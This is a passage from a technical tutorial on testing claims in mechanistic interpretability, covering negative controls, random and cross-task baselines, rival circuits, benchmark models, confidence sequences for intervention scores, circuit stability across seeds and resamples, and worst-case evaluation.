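| Copying activations from the answering run changes the explaining run | Any foreign activation would do so | Activations from a run with another cue, or from neutral text |
| A direction in the activations reveals the cue | The model doesn't use the direction | A direction fitted to shuffled cue labels |

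Eftekharizadeh measured the effect on next-token probabilities at one point in the explanation, and separately on the finished text. He fixed the controls and decision rules in advance and used separate data for the final test. Otherwise, he could have kept trying layers and methods until one seemed to work.

None of the three kinds of evidence passed in the three models named above. The most promising result was a direction that predicted the cue with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Intervening on this direction had a larger effect than intervening on a random direction matched to the spread of the activations, so an ordinary random control would have supported the claim. But a direction fitted to shuffled labels reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect, so at least that much of it did not depend on which option the cue named.

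Comparing directions of equal length doesn't guarantee a fair test. If an activation is (4, 1), removing its component along (1, 0) changes it by 4, while removing its component along (0, 1) changes it by only 1. The first removal may have the larger effect simply because it changes the activation more. Eftekharizadeh therefore also compares the sizes of the changes.

This check matters for the fourth model, which passed on one measure. The intervention and its control changed the activations by different amounts, so the result may not be specific to the cue. The design also confounds two changes. If the model has chosen option B, replacing a cue for B with a cue for C changes the option named and makes the cue disagree with the answer, and the explanation may be sensitive only to the disagreement. Comparing two cues that both disagree with the answer would separate these possibilities, but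 then neither cue could have been the reason for the answer.

A failed test means only that the evidence didn't establish that the explanation uses the cue through the parts and directions tested. The explanation may still draw on the cue by another route, so Eftekharizadeh doesn't conclude that the models' explanations ignore it.

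## Ruling out non-specific effects and rival explanations

Suppose we claim that three attention heads detect negative film reviews, and ablating them stops a model from rating "The film was dull" as negative. Our claim may be right, but we would see the same result if the heads responded only to the word "dull", or only to sentences that begin "The film was", or if the ablation did so much damage that the model could no longer rate anything. Researchers have to rule out these possibilities, and then ask whether a different explanation would pass the same tests.

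### Four negative controls

*When Circuits Are Too Broad*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes four checks under the name of mechanistic unit tests. Applied to the film reviews, they look like this:

| Check | Example | If the explanation is right, ablating the heads |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite that shouldn't matter | "I found the film dull" | Still changes the rating |
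| Matched negative | "The film was never dull" | Leaves the rating alone |
| Off-target damage | Verb agreement, closing quotation marks | Has little effect on these tasks |
| Cheap baseline with the same budget | Three heads whose activity differs most between good and bad reviews | Works better than ablating the baseline heads |

The matched negative keeps the word "dull" and the sentence template but reverses the meaning. If the ablation changes the rating of this sentence too, the heads probably respond to the word. Before concluding this, we should check how the intact model rates the sentence. If it wrongly rates "never dull" as negative, heads that respond to reviews the model classifies as negative would also be active here.

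The evidence for the protocol is a controlled case study and a small pilot on distilgpt2, a compressed version of GPT-2. In both, examining only the target behaviour missed failures involving shared words and negation. This shows that such failures can occur, but not how common they are among published circuits.

Rewriting the prompts matters because researchers usually find a circuit on prompts with a single format. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small on prompts that challenge the assumptions of its proposed algorithm. They concluded that circuits may be more flexible and general than researchers had recognised. This finding supports the choice of heads more than the description of what they do. If the heads still find the right name on prompts where the algorithm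 should fail, the algorithm is at best a partial explanation of their behaviour.

### Target effect against off-target damage

Researchers can remove a quarter of a part's contribution, all of it, or more than all of it by reversing its sign. Stronger interventions tend to have larger effects on every task, so a comparison at one strength can mislead. The specificity frontier in *When Circuits Are Too Broad* is a curve that plots the target effect against off-target damage over a range of strengths. Here are some invented figures, showing how far each score falls:

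| Strength | Circuit: target | Circuit: other tasks | Baseline: target | Baseline: other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | 1% | 15% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 2% | 35% | 15% |
| 1 | 60% | 5% | 70% | 40% |

At full strength the baseline has the larger effect on the target, but it does eight times as much damage to other tasks. If we allow at most 5 per cent damage to those tasks, the circuit lowers the target score by 60 per cent, while the baseline lowers it by 15 per cent. Like the specificity score, the curve depends on which other tasks the researcher includes.

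### Comparing a circuit with random sets

The cheapest baseline is a random set of parts. Suppose we ablate a proposed circuit, and then a random set of equal size:

| Ablated | Fall in target score | Fall in scores on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed circuit | 60% | 5% |
| Random set | 20% | 18% |

Removing the circuit lowers the target score by 60 percentage points. Removing the random set of parts lowers performance on any task by about a fifth, so roughly 40 of those 60 points are due to which parts were removed. Removing the circuit also lowers the target score by 55 points more than it lowers the other scores, compared with 2 points for the random set, so general damage can't explain the result.

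The damage to other tasks matters too. If removing the circuit had lowered the other scores by 55 per cent, it would still have reduced the target score more than removing the random set did, but the obvious explanation would be that the model needs those parts for tasks in general.

A single random set may be unusually harmful or harmless. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, drew ten for each group of heads, from the same layers, in three models with about a billion active parameters. Xu chose the heads by where they attend. These are some of the falls in accuracy, in percentage points, with the standard deviation over the ten sets:

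| Model and task | Proposed heads attend to | Proposed heads | Random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE 1B-7B, IOI | The right name | 18 | 0.5 ± 5.1 |
| Pythia 1B, IOI | The subject | 33 | 4.4 ± 7.3 |
| OLMo 1B, IOI | The subject | 32 | 6.6 ± 9.3 |
| OLMo 1B, continuing a sequence | Their own position | 81 | 57.5 ± 18.1 |

The fall of 81 points is the largest but the least convincing. It is only 1.3 standard deviations beyond the random average, while the fall of 18 points is 3.4 beyond it. The 81-point group includes heads in the first layer, where the model processes its raw input and removing almost anything can severely harm performance. Xu warns that random sets from the first two layers vary too much to be a good baseline. The third row shows why using too few random sets is risky. In Xu's first comparison, the random control raised accuracy by 5 points, which made the proposed heads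 look infinitely more important. Over ten sets, the control lowered accuracy by 6.6 points.

Researchers also need to check the direction of the effect. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) reports that ablating a group of heads in OLMoE had an effect 5.6 standard deviations away from that of random ablations, but the ablation improved the model's predictions. This refutes the claim that the model relies on these heads for the texts tested. The heads could still take part in the computation, as the Negative Name Mover Heads do in GPT-2 small.

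### A harder comparison: circuits for other tasks

A circuit easily beats random sets of components if it consists of parts that every task needs. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Michael Li and Nishant Subramani therefore also compared each circuit with those for other tasks. They used six tasks and five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. For each task, the circuit contained the heads and MLPs that ranked in the top 10 per cent by importance on at least half of the examples.

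On most tasks, ablating the circuit did more damage than ablating a random set with the same number of heads and MLPs. But ablating another task's circuit did nearly as much. Li and Subramani measured this with a specificity gap:

Specificity gap = fall in accuracy from ablating the task's own circuit − average fall from ablating the other tasks' circuits

If ablating the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 50 points, and ablating the other five circuits lowers it by 48 on average, the gap is 2. The table gives the average gaps for two search methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching, which replaces the gradient in EAP-IG with a different importance signal. It also gives the median share of one example's important parts that the task's circuit covers:

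| Circuit made of | Gap, EAP-IG | Gap, relevance patching | Share covered, EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 88.6% |
| Single MLP neurons | 29.4 points | 26.8 points | 3.9% |

The circuits of attention heads and MLPs describe most examples of a task but hardly distinguish one task from another. The neuron circuits are specific to their task, but they leave out nearly all the neurons that matter on a typical example. In Gemma-2-2B, sparse-autoencoder features behaved much like neurons, so they didn't solve the problem.

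A circuit can be correct even if the gap is small. In Llama-3.2-3B, the six EAP-IG circuits share 17 parts, 14 of them MLPs, and the model may reuse these for general work. If so, the model does use these parts for addition, but they aren't specific to it.

### Passing the controls is not enough

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tests what happens after an explanation has passed its negative controls. The experiment used sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. Each feature's label was the next token most over-represented when the feature was active, and the feature passed if that token was more than four times as common as usual. In all 16 tests on deliberately meaningless features, such as random directions, the features failed, as they should.

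The researchers then took the real features that had passed the first test and ablated them on new text. They counted a label as supported if predictions of the labelled token worsened significantly more than other predictions. This happened for 45 per cent of the features, compared with 0.5 per cent of control features with similar activity. The labels therefore carry real information, but more than half of those that passed the first test were not supported by the second.

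Some of the unsupported labels may still be right, because an ablation test can miss a small effect. Researchers need positive controls, cases where they know the effect exists, to find out how sensitive the test is. The study by Eftekharizadeh had none, and without them a failed test leaves a claim unestablished rather than refuted.

### When several explanations pass

An explanation can also pass every test a researcher has planned while a rival passes them too. Consider a network with two inputs, *a* and *b*, each on (1) or off (0). It should answer yes if exactly one is on. Four hidden units contribute these amounts, and the network answers yes if the total is above 0.5:

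| Input (*a*, *b*) | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| (1, 1) | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

There are 16 possible circuits, counting the empty one. If we set the units outside each circuit to zero, six of the 16 answer correctly on every input. Two of these six, one made of units 1 and 2 and the other of units 3 and 4, would fail on some input if we removed either unit. The first computes "at least one input is on, but not both". The second computes "only *a* is on, or only *b* is on". The two circuits are equally accurate and equally small, but they describe different algorithms.

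Even a single circuit can have two readings. Unit 1 could represent whether any input is on, or it could count how many are on. Both readings give the right answer on all four inputs.

Méloux and colleagues studied this problem in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* by training networks on simple logical functions like this one. The networks were small enough to check every candidate explanation. The researchers tried both finding a circuit and then interpreting it, and starting with an algorithm and then searching for activations that matched its variables. Neither strategy led to a unique explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, one circuit had several interpretations, several algorithms aligned with the same network, and one algorithm could align with different parts of a network. They found these alignments without using the unrestricted maps that make almost any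 algorithm fit.

The networks are tiny, but language models show signs of the same problem. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), changing the settings of a search method produces many different circuits in GPT-2 small. Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, measuring the overlap between two circuits as the number of parts they share divided by the number that appear in either. For the same task, the two methods' circuits of heads and MLPs had an overlap of only 0.23. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, so the search method affected the result more than the task did. Different circuits can still be parts of the same mechanism, though. In the four-unit network, one search might return units 1 and 2 and another units 3 and 4, and each would have found half of the same redundant computation.

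### Choosing between explanations

Méloux and colleagues ask whether an explanation has to be unique. Someone who wants to control a model may accept any explanation that predicts the effects of the planned interventions, even if others exist. This is reasonable for a narrow purpose, but less so for someone who wants to know whether a model is biased, as in Lee and colleagues' hypothetical example of the "doctor" or "male" neuron.

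Stricter criteria would exclude some candidates. An obvious one is simplicity, which reduces the six working circuits in the four-unit network to two. But it gives no basis for choosing between those two, and it excludes the circuit with all four units, which is the only one that describes everything the network does.

New interventions are more informative. If units 1 and 2 were the whole mechanism, setting unit 1 to zero on the input (1, 0) would change the answer to no. The network still answers yes, because unit 3 contributes 1. Setting unit 3 to zero refutes the other pair in the same way. We can also test the two readings of unit 1. Suppose we keep only units 1 and 2, run the input (1, 0), and give unit 1 its value from (1, 1). The total should stay at 1 if unit 1 represents whether any input is on, and rise to 2 if it represents how many are on. It rises to 2. The answer is yes in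 both cases, so we would miss the difference if we recorded only the answer.

The intervention has to suit the question. *poking and editing the circuits*, a forum post, compares rival subcircuits by changing a part's value and checking how closely each subcircuit follows the full model. One subcircuit followed it slightly better than another. When the changes went far outside the normal range, most subcircuits passed, which made the test useless for comparing them. This is probably because the networks use tanh, which levels off for large inputs, so every subcircuit gave nearly the same output.

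Interventions can rule out rival explanations, but nobody can list all the rivals in a large model beforehand. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* examines the open question of when equivalent circuits arise. Until researchers can answer it, reporting that a circuit passed and that specific alternatives failed is safer than claiming to have found the one correct circuit.

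### Testing the tests

A test can't support an explanation if it also accepts explanations known to be false. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* applies this idea to claims that a particular map translates one layer's activations into another's in Pythia models. The usual evidence includes a similarity score called CKA, which compares the two sets of activations without using the map, so scrambling the map with a random rotation doesn't change the score. A test that required either a high CKA or accurate reconstruction accepted 12 of 20 false maps. A better test changes an activation, carries the change through the map, and checks whether the mapped change has the same effect on the output. This test rejected every false map and accepted the genuine one in all four settings.

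For circuits, researchers can build models whose mechanism they know, such as the Tracr model X-Proportion. But most weights and activations in Tracr models are zero, so a search method may work on them and fail on ordinary models. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) provides 86 more realistic small transformers trained to follow chosen circuits. Eighty-five follow Tracr algorithms, and one follows a simplified IOI circuit.

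Gupta and colleagues' training method assigns each step of the algorithm to a part of the transformer, then adjusts the weights until interchange interventions on that part have the predicted effect. A transformer can meet this condition even if unassigned parts also influence the output. Suppose the algorithm is 3*x* + 2 and part A computes it, but two unassigned parts add *x* and −*x*. The output is right and swapping A has the predicted effect, because the two extra terms cancel. Gupta and colleagues therefore swap the unassigned parts too, and penalise any change in the output. They trained the 16 main models until both kinds of swap gave the right result every time on separate validation inputs.

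They then scored five search methods on how well each distinguished the known circuit's edges from all others. ACDC did significantly better than EAP and two versions of subnetwork probing, which uses gradient descent to learn which parts to keep. It did not differ significantly from EAP-IG. An earlier comparison, which mostly used circuits people had found by hand, had shown no clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing.

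Failure on InterpBench may reflect how Gupta and colleagues made its models. EAP did poorly on the benchmark, but it depends on gradients, and they noticed that gradients in their models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models to perfection. On IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP did about as well as EAP-IG in the MIB benchmark, although MIB measures faithfulness rather than agreement with a known circuit. Gupta and colleagues regard InterpBench as a minimum standard because, they argue, a method that fails on such simple models won't succeed on large ones, but EAP's results make this doubtful.

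Success on InterpBench may not carry over to language models either. Each InterpBench model runs one algorithm, while a language model performs many tasks with the same parts. The penalty on unassigned parts also discourages backup heads, which cause much of the difficulty in GPT-2 small. Even the "known" circuits depend on the intervention used. With mean ablation, only parts inside the circuit affected the output, but with zero ablation, parts outside it did too. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the circuits may not be entirely correct, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

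Similarly, the Tracr circuits did better than those from trained transformers in the tests by Shi and colleagues. The circuits proposed for the trained transformers may be wrong, or these models may not contain circuits as tidy as the tests assume.

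## Sampling error, stability and what to report

Suppose a swap produces the predicted output in 92 of 100 runs. Another 100 runs might give 87 or 96, so we can't yet claim that the explanation succeeds at least 90 per cent of the time. Asiaee's method, Certified Interventional Fidelity, attaches a margin of error to such scores. The margin covers only random variation in which tests were sampled. Researchers need to check separately whether they would find the same circuit or features again, and how badly the explanation fails on its worst inputs.

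### From a score to a claim

Asiaee asks the researcher to begin by stating:

- the input distribution, which is the rule for drawing prompts (for example, IOI templates filled with random names)
- the intervention distribution, which is the rule for choosing what to alter and what to insert
- a score between 0 and 1 for each run

The claim is then about θ, the average score over everything these rules could produce. Some scores already lie between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Asiaee clips others to that range, so a circuit that recovers 150 per cent of the logit difference on a prompt scores 1. Clipping stops a few extreme prompts from dominating the average, but it also changes the quantity being measured. If a circuit recovers 50 per cent on one prompt and 150 per cent on another, the average is 100 per cent before clipping and 75 per cent after.

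Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin that holds for any scores in this range. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average of *n* independent runs lies within ε of θ, where:

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2*n*)

For 95 per cent confidence, δ is 0.05. After 100 runs the margin is 0.136, so 92 successes are compatible with a true rate as low as 78 per cent. Solving for *n* gives the number of runs needed:

*n* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

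A margin of 0.05 takes 738 independent runs, and a margin of 0.01 takes 18,445. If we try ten swaps on each of 100 prompts, we get 1,000 results, but results from the same prompt aren't independent, so setting *n* to 1,000 would make the margin too small.

### Checking results before the test is over

Hoeffding's margin is valid if the researcher fixes the number of runs in advance. In practice, people check the results as they come in and stop when the evidence looks convincing. Each check is another chance for a lucky streak to put the result above the target. Twenty independent tests, each with a 5 per cent chance of error, would have a 64 per cent chance of at least one error. Repeated checks of one growing sample overlap, so the risk is lower, but the 5 per cent limit no longer applies.

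A confidence sequence solves this problem. It gives an interval after every run, with at least a 95 per cent chance that all of the intervals contain θ, so the researcher can stop at any time. Asiaee's simpler version spreads the permitted error over all possible checks:

δₙ = 6δ / (π²*n*²)

The first check gets 3.04 per cent, the second 0.76 per cent and the third 0.34 per cent, and the whole series adds up to 5 per cent. Using δₙ in place of δ in Hoeffding's formula widens the margin after 738 runs from 0.05 to 0.109. Reaching 0.05 takes 4,172 runs.

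Hoeffding's formula is cautious because it allows for the most variable scores possible, half of them 0 and half of them 1. If nearly every run scores 1, we can be sure of the average much sooner. A betting sequence makes use of this. For each possible value *m* of the true average, we imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets against *m*. A run with score *Y* multiplies the gambler's money by:

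1 + λ(*Y* − *m*)

The gambler chooses the stake λ before each run. If *m* is the true average, the game is fair, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. We can therefore reject any *m* for which the money reaches 20 units. For example, if every run scores 1, *m* is 0.90 and the stake is 0.5, the money grows by 5 per cent per run and passes 20 units after 62 runs. Asiaee's gambler starts with no stake and raises it gradually. When he compared a network with an unaltered copy of itself, this method took 64 runs to establish a score of at least 0.90, compared with 889 for the Hoeffding sequence.

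To test both sequences, he ran 500 simulated evaluations, checking after every ten runs and stopping as soon as the interval excluded a chosen value. The 95 per cent betting intervals contained the true average in 96.6 per cent of the evaluations, and the Hoeffding intervals did so in all of them. He did not test an ordinary fixed-size interval the same way, so the experiment doesn't show how much repeated checking would have reduced its coverage.

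Testing many candidates carries a similar risk, since the one with the highest score may have scored well by chance. The simplest remedy is to divide δ by the number of candidates. Testing all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small with a margin of 0.05 then takes 1,732 runs per head instead of 738.

### Results on handwritten digits and IOI

Asiaee trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, then simplified its second hidden layer of 512 units in four ways. He tested each simplified network with interchange interventions between pairs of images, checking whether it still gave the same digit as the original. These are the scores with 256 units kept:

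| Method | Each value swapped with probability 0.5 | Each value swapped with probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the units whose activations vary most | 0.689 | 0.990 |
| Merge units | 0.559 | 0.984 |
| Keep random units | 0.521 | 0.954 |
| Structured pruning | 0.105 | Never reached 0.90 |

The margin of error in the middle column is 0.046, so none of these networks comes close to 0.90 under heavy swapping. But the same simplification can score 0.69 or 0.99 depending on how many values the test swaps. The margin of error doesn't account for that choice, so the claim has to state the intervention distribution.

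Some differences between methods were too small for the data to support, such as the scores of 0.493 and 0.483 for the first two methods with 128 units kept and heavy swapping. With 256 units, Asiaee compared merging with random selection on the same images and swaps, which removes much of the shared variation. The difference of 0.033 was within the Hoeffding sequence's margin of 0.067, so it could have been chance, but it exceeded the betting sequence's margin of 0.016.

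Betting also needed fewer runs. Under light swapping, it established that the first method's score was at least 0.90 after 64 runs, compared with 1,141 for the Hoeffding sequence. For a threshold of 0.95, it needed 252 runs, compared with 6,888. Asiaee estimates that betting usually reduces the number of runs by a factor of 10 to 30. The reduction should be smaller when scores are split evenly between 0 and 1, because Hoeffding's formula already assumes that much variation.

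In one experiment on indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, the activations of 3 to 13 heads were copied from the original prompt into a corrupted one to measure how much of the logit difference this restored. After 2,000 runs, the averages for five sets of heads ranged from 0.959 to 0.972. The Hoeffding margin of 0.070 was too wide to separate any of them. The betting margin of about 0.005 was narrow enough to rank the 13-head set above the 7-head set, but not to separate the sets of 9, 11 and 13 heads, which averaged 0.970, 0.971 and 0.972.

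Estimating a score more precisely doesn't make the test stricter, so a narrow interval around the score from a lenient test can't show that a circuit is complete. Three Name Mover Heads alone scored 0.964, and 840 runs were enough to establish a score of at least 0.95, although the mechanism involves many more heads.

### Searching for failures without changing the claim

After seeing some failures, a researcher may want to try more interventions of the same kind. A plain average would then make the explanation look worse than it is on the stated distribution. Asiaee corrects for this by multiplying each score by a weight:

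*w* = Π(*i*) / *q*(*i*)

Here Π(*i*) is the probability of intervention *i* under the stated distribution, and *q*(*i*) is the probability with which the researcher actually chose it.

Suppose 90 per cent of the stated interventions are in early layers and fail 2 per cent of the time, while the other 10 per cent are in late layers and fail 40 per cent of the time. The overall failure rate is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 5.8 per cent. If, to find more failures, we sample early and late layers equally often, the unweighted rate rises to 21 per cent. Weighting early-layer results by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and late-layer results by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 brings the rate back to 0.5 × 1.8 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.40 = 5.8 per cent.

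The researcher can change *q* as results arrive but must fix it before each run. Asiaee draws a share α of the runs from the search and the rest from the stated distribution. This keeps every weight below 1/(1 − α), or about 1.43 when α is 0.3, so no single run can dominate the average.

His experiments don't show that searching saves runs. In one, he tried to establish that a simplified digit network with a score of about 0.55 was below 0.70. Over five trials, ordinary sampling took a median of 88 runs and a search guided by earlier failures took 118, though the search needed fewer runs in three of the trials. In another, establishing that a network was above 0.90 took 1,217 runs with ordinary sampling and 3,800 with the guided search. He concludes that searching is better suited to finding failures than to confirming high scores. But nearly half the runs in the first experiment failed,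 so failures were easy to find without a search. A search should help most when failures are rare, which he didn't test.

### Would the same search find the same circuit?

All these margins take the circuit as given, but a search on slightly different data may return another one. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* measures this for circuits found with EAP-IG. The researchers created 100 versions of each dataset by drawing prompts from it at random with replacement, a procedure called bootstrapping, and repeated the search on each version. They also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. The table shows the average overlap between pairs of circuits (edges in both divided by edges in either):

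| Task and model | Resampled data | New data | Paraphrased prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Comparing years, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Comparing years, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |

The researchers conclude that circuits depend heavily on which prompts are sampled and less on how they are worded. The gap between the first two columns is odd, though, because a resampled dataset should normally vary about as much as a new one of the same size. The experiments may have differed in some other way. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, the circuits disagreed with the model on 66 per cent of prompts in the resampling experiment, but on only 15 per cent with new data. The low overlaps may therefore partly reflect poor circuits.

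One cause of the instability is that an edge's effect varies from prompt to prompt. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of the exact effect was often about half the mean, and for EAP's estimates it often exceeded the mean. Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise, but the search has to either include or exclude each edge, so small errors can still change the circuit. If two edges have true average effects of 1.00 and 0.98, and each estimate is typically off by 0.05, chance largely determines which one ranks higher. A circuit with room for only one of them will therefore keep changing from one sample of prompts to the next.

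The search settings also affect the resulting circuit. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two circuits for comparing years had an overlap of only 0.086, although both disagreed with the model at a similar rate, on about 20 per cent of prompts. The two searches differed in how they averaged edge scores and in what they inserted. Across 330 circuits found with various settings for the same task in GPT-2 small, 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in at least one circuit, but only 7 appeared in more than 80 per cent. A claim about those 7 edges is much safer than a claim about any single circuit.

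The study tentatively suggests calling a circuit stable if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets. Of the eight combinations of model and task, only verb agreement in GPT-2 small met this standard. The threshold is harder to meet for small circuits. If two circuits of 6 edges differ in one edge each, their overlap is 5/7, or 0.71. Two circuits of 100 edges can differ in ten edges each and still have an overlap of 90/110, or 0.82. Reporting the size of the circuit and how often each edge recurs avoids this problem.

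### Seeds, paraphrases and settings

Methods that involve training also depend on the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights. Barez and colleagues propose repeating the method with *K* seeds and averaging the similarity between every two results:

Cross-seed agreement = Σ Align(Fᵢ, Fⱼ) / (*K*(*K* − 1)), summed over all *i* ≠ *j*

Fᵢ is the set of features or parts found with seed *i*, and Align is a measure of similarity that suits the method.

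Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured agreement between SAEs for an MLP layer in Pythia-160M. Each SAE had 32,768 features and saw the same text in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once with the encoder directions and once with the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

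Only 42 per cent of features were shared between SAEs trained with different random seeds. For SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. Adding more seeds increased the share of features with a match only slowly. With nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the others. Agreement was lower for larger dictionaries and for SAEs with more features active at once, and higher after longer training. ReLU SAEs, the traditional design, agreed more than TopK SAEs.

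A feature that appears with only one seed may still be meaningful. One such feature was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 for predicting when it was active, although its closest match in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. A researcher could still intervene on this feature to test what it does in the model. The low agreement counts against the broader claim that the dictionary is a complete list of the model's features. Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE as one useful way of dividing up the activations.

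High agreement can also be misleading if the runs share a seed. Every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose suspect this explains why other researchers found similar features in neighbouring layers.

For paraphrases, Barez and colleagues compare the effect *s* of an intervention on several wordings of the same prompt:

Paraphrase consistency = E[1 − Var(*s*) / E(*s*²)]

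The variance and the inner average run over the wordings of one prompt, and the outer average runs over prompts. If an ablation lowers the logit difference by 3 on one wording and by 1 on another, the variance is 1 and the average of *s*² is 5, so the consistency is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. Effects of 1 and −1 give a consistency of 0. Two effects of 0.01 give a consistency of 1 despite being tiny, so a report should give the effect size alongside the consistency score.

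Their measure of sensitivity to settings is the highest result minus the lowest, divided by the average. It can hide large changes in the circuit if we apply it only to performance. In the comparison of settings for the year task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, six of the seven circuits disagreed with the model on 19 or 20 per cent of prompts. The sensitivity across those six is 0.05, even though they include the two circuits with an overlap of only 0.086.

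### Average and worst-case performance

An explanation that succeeds on 98 per cent of inputs may fail on every input of one particular kind. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, therefore looked for the inputs on which three published circuits differ most from the full model. They paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted prompts, replaced all activations outside the circuit with those from the corrupted prompt, and computed the KL divergence for all million pairs. They also tried pairs in which both prompts shared details that shouldn't affect the task, such as the object and place in IOI.

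| Circuit | Pairs | Average | 99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Any | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| IOI | Matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Python documentation | Any | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Python documentation | Matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Comparing years | Any | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Comparing years | Matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

Even with matched pairs, the IOI circuit's largest divergence from the full model was 15 times its average. The prompts with the largest divergences look ordinary. In one, Jacob gives a necklace to Stephen, and the full model predicts "Stephen" while the circuit predicts "Jacob" with high confidence. The worst results often involved a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso speculate that parts of the model outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic.

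The inserted activations can also cause failures. In seven of the ten worst pairs for the documentation circuit, the corrupted prompt was the same piece of code, which has a parameter called "file". In all seven, the circuit predicted "file", a word that doesn't appear in the original prompt. Testing each bad prompt with many corrupted prompts can separate the two causes. If the circuit fails with nearly all of them, it probably lacks something the prompt requires.

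The year circuit did best, although it had failed three of Shi and colleagues' hypothesis tests. Its worst unmatched pairs involved years late in a century, such as 1694, which leave few valid answers. The circuit still gave the same top answer as the model in the ten worst pairs.

The largest value in a sample can be lower than the true worst case. If an explanation fails on one input in 1,000, there is a 37 per cent chance that 1,000 random runs will miss the failure. Percentiles are easier to bound. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that 1,049 independent runs are enough to bound the 99th percentile with 95 per cent confidence, using the sixth-largest value as the upper bound. They treat their own million pairs as only 1,000 runs, because each prompt appears in 1,000 pairs and the pairs are therefore not independent.

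Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) later replaced sampling with proof in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. They join a model and its circuit into one network with a shared input, then use verification software to calculate a limit on how far the two outputs can differ anywhere in a continuous region, such as all images within a small distance of a given one. A second guarantee covers every value that inputs in the region could produce for the activations inserted outside the circuit. In tests on vision models, the method produced circuits with proven limits, while tiny changes to the input broke circuits found by sampling.

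These guarantees hold only within the chosen region. They are also harder to apply to language models, because text changes by whole tokens. A continuous region around a prompt's embeddings consists mostly of vectors that no text would produce, so a circuit could fail the proof because of inputs that never occur. The region would also exclude most ordinary rewordings, such as changing "drink" to "necklace".

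### What to report

Asiaee's own checklist covers the distributions, the score, the confidence sequence, adaptive sampling and multiple comparisons. Barez and colleagues add baselines, stability and failure cases, and want researchers to publish unfavourable results along with favourable ones. This table combines their advice with the other checks above, using an invented report on an IOI circuit:

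| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and claim | In GPT-2 small, restoring these 13 heads brings back the preference for the right name |
| Inputs | 15 templates with random names, places and objects |
| Intervention | Copy the heads' activations from the original prompt into one with three unrelated names |
| Score | Share of the logit difference recovered, clipped to between 0 and 1 |
| Runs and stopping rule | 738 independently drawn prompts, a number fixed in advance |
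| Result and margin | 0.94 ± 0.05 at 95 per cent confidence |
| Candidates tried | Eight circuits, with the final one chosen on separate prompts |
| Adaptive sampling | None (otherwise, give α and the weights) |
| Controls | The same test on ten random sets of 13 heads from the same layers, plus the effect on other tasks |
| Stability | Average overlap of 0.74 over 100 resampled datasets, a list of the heads that recur, and results for paraphrases and other settings |
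| Worst inputs | The 99th percentile of the KL divergence, with the ten worst prompts printed in full |
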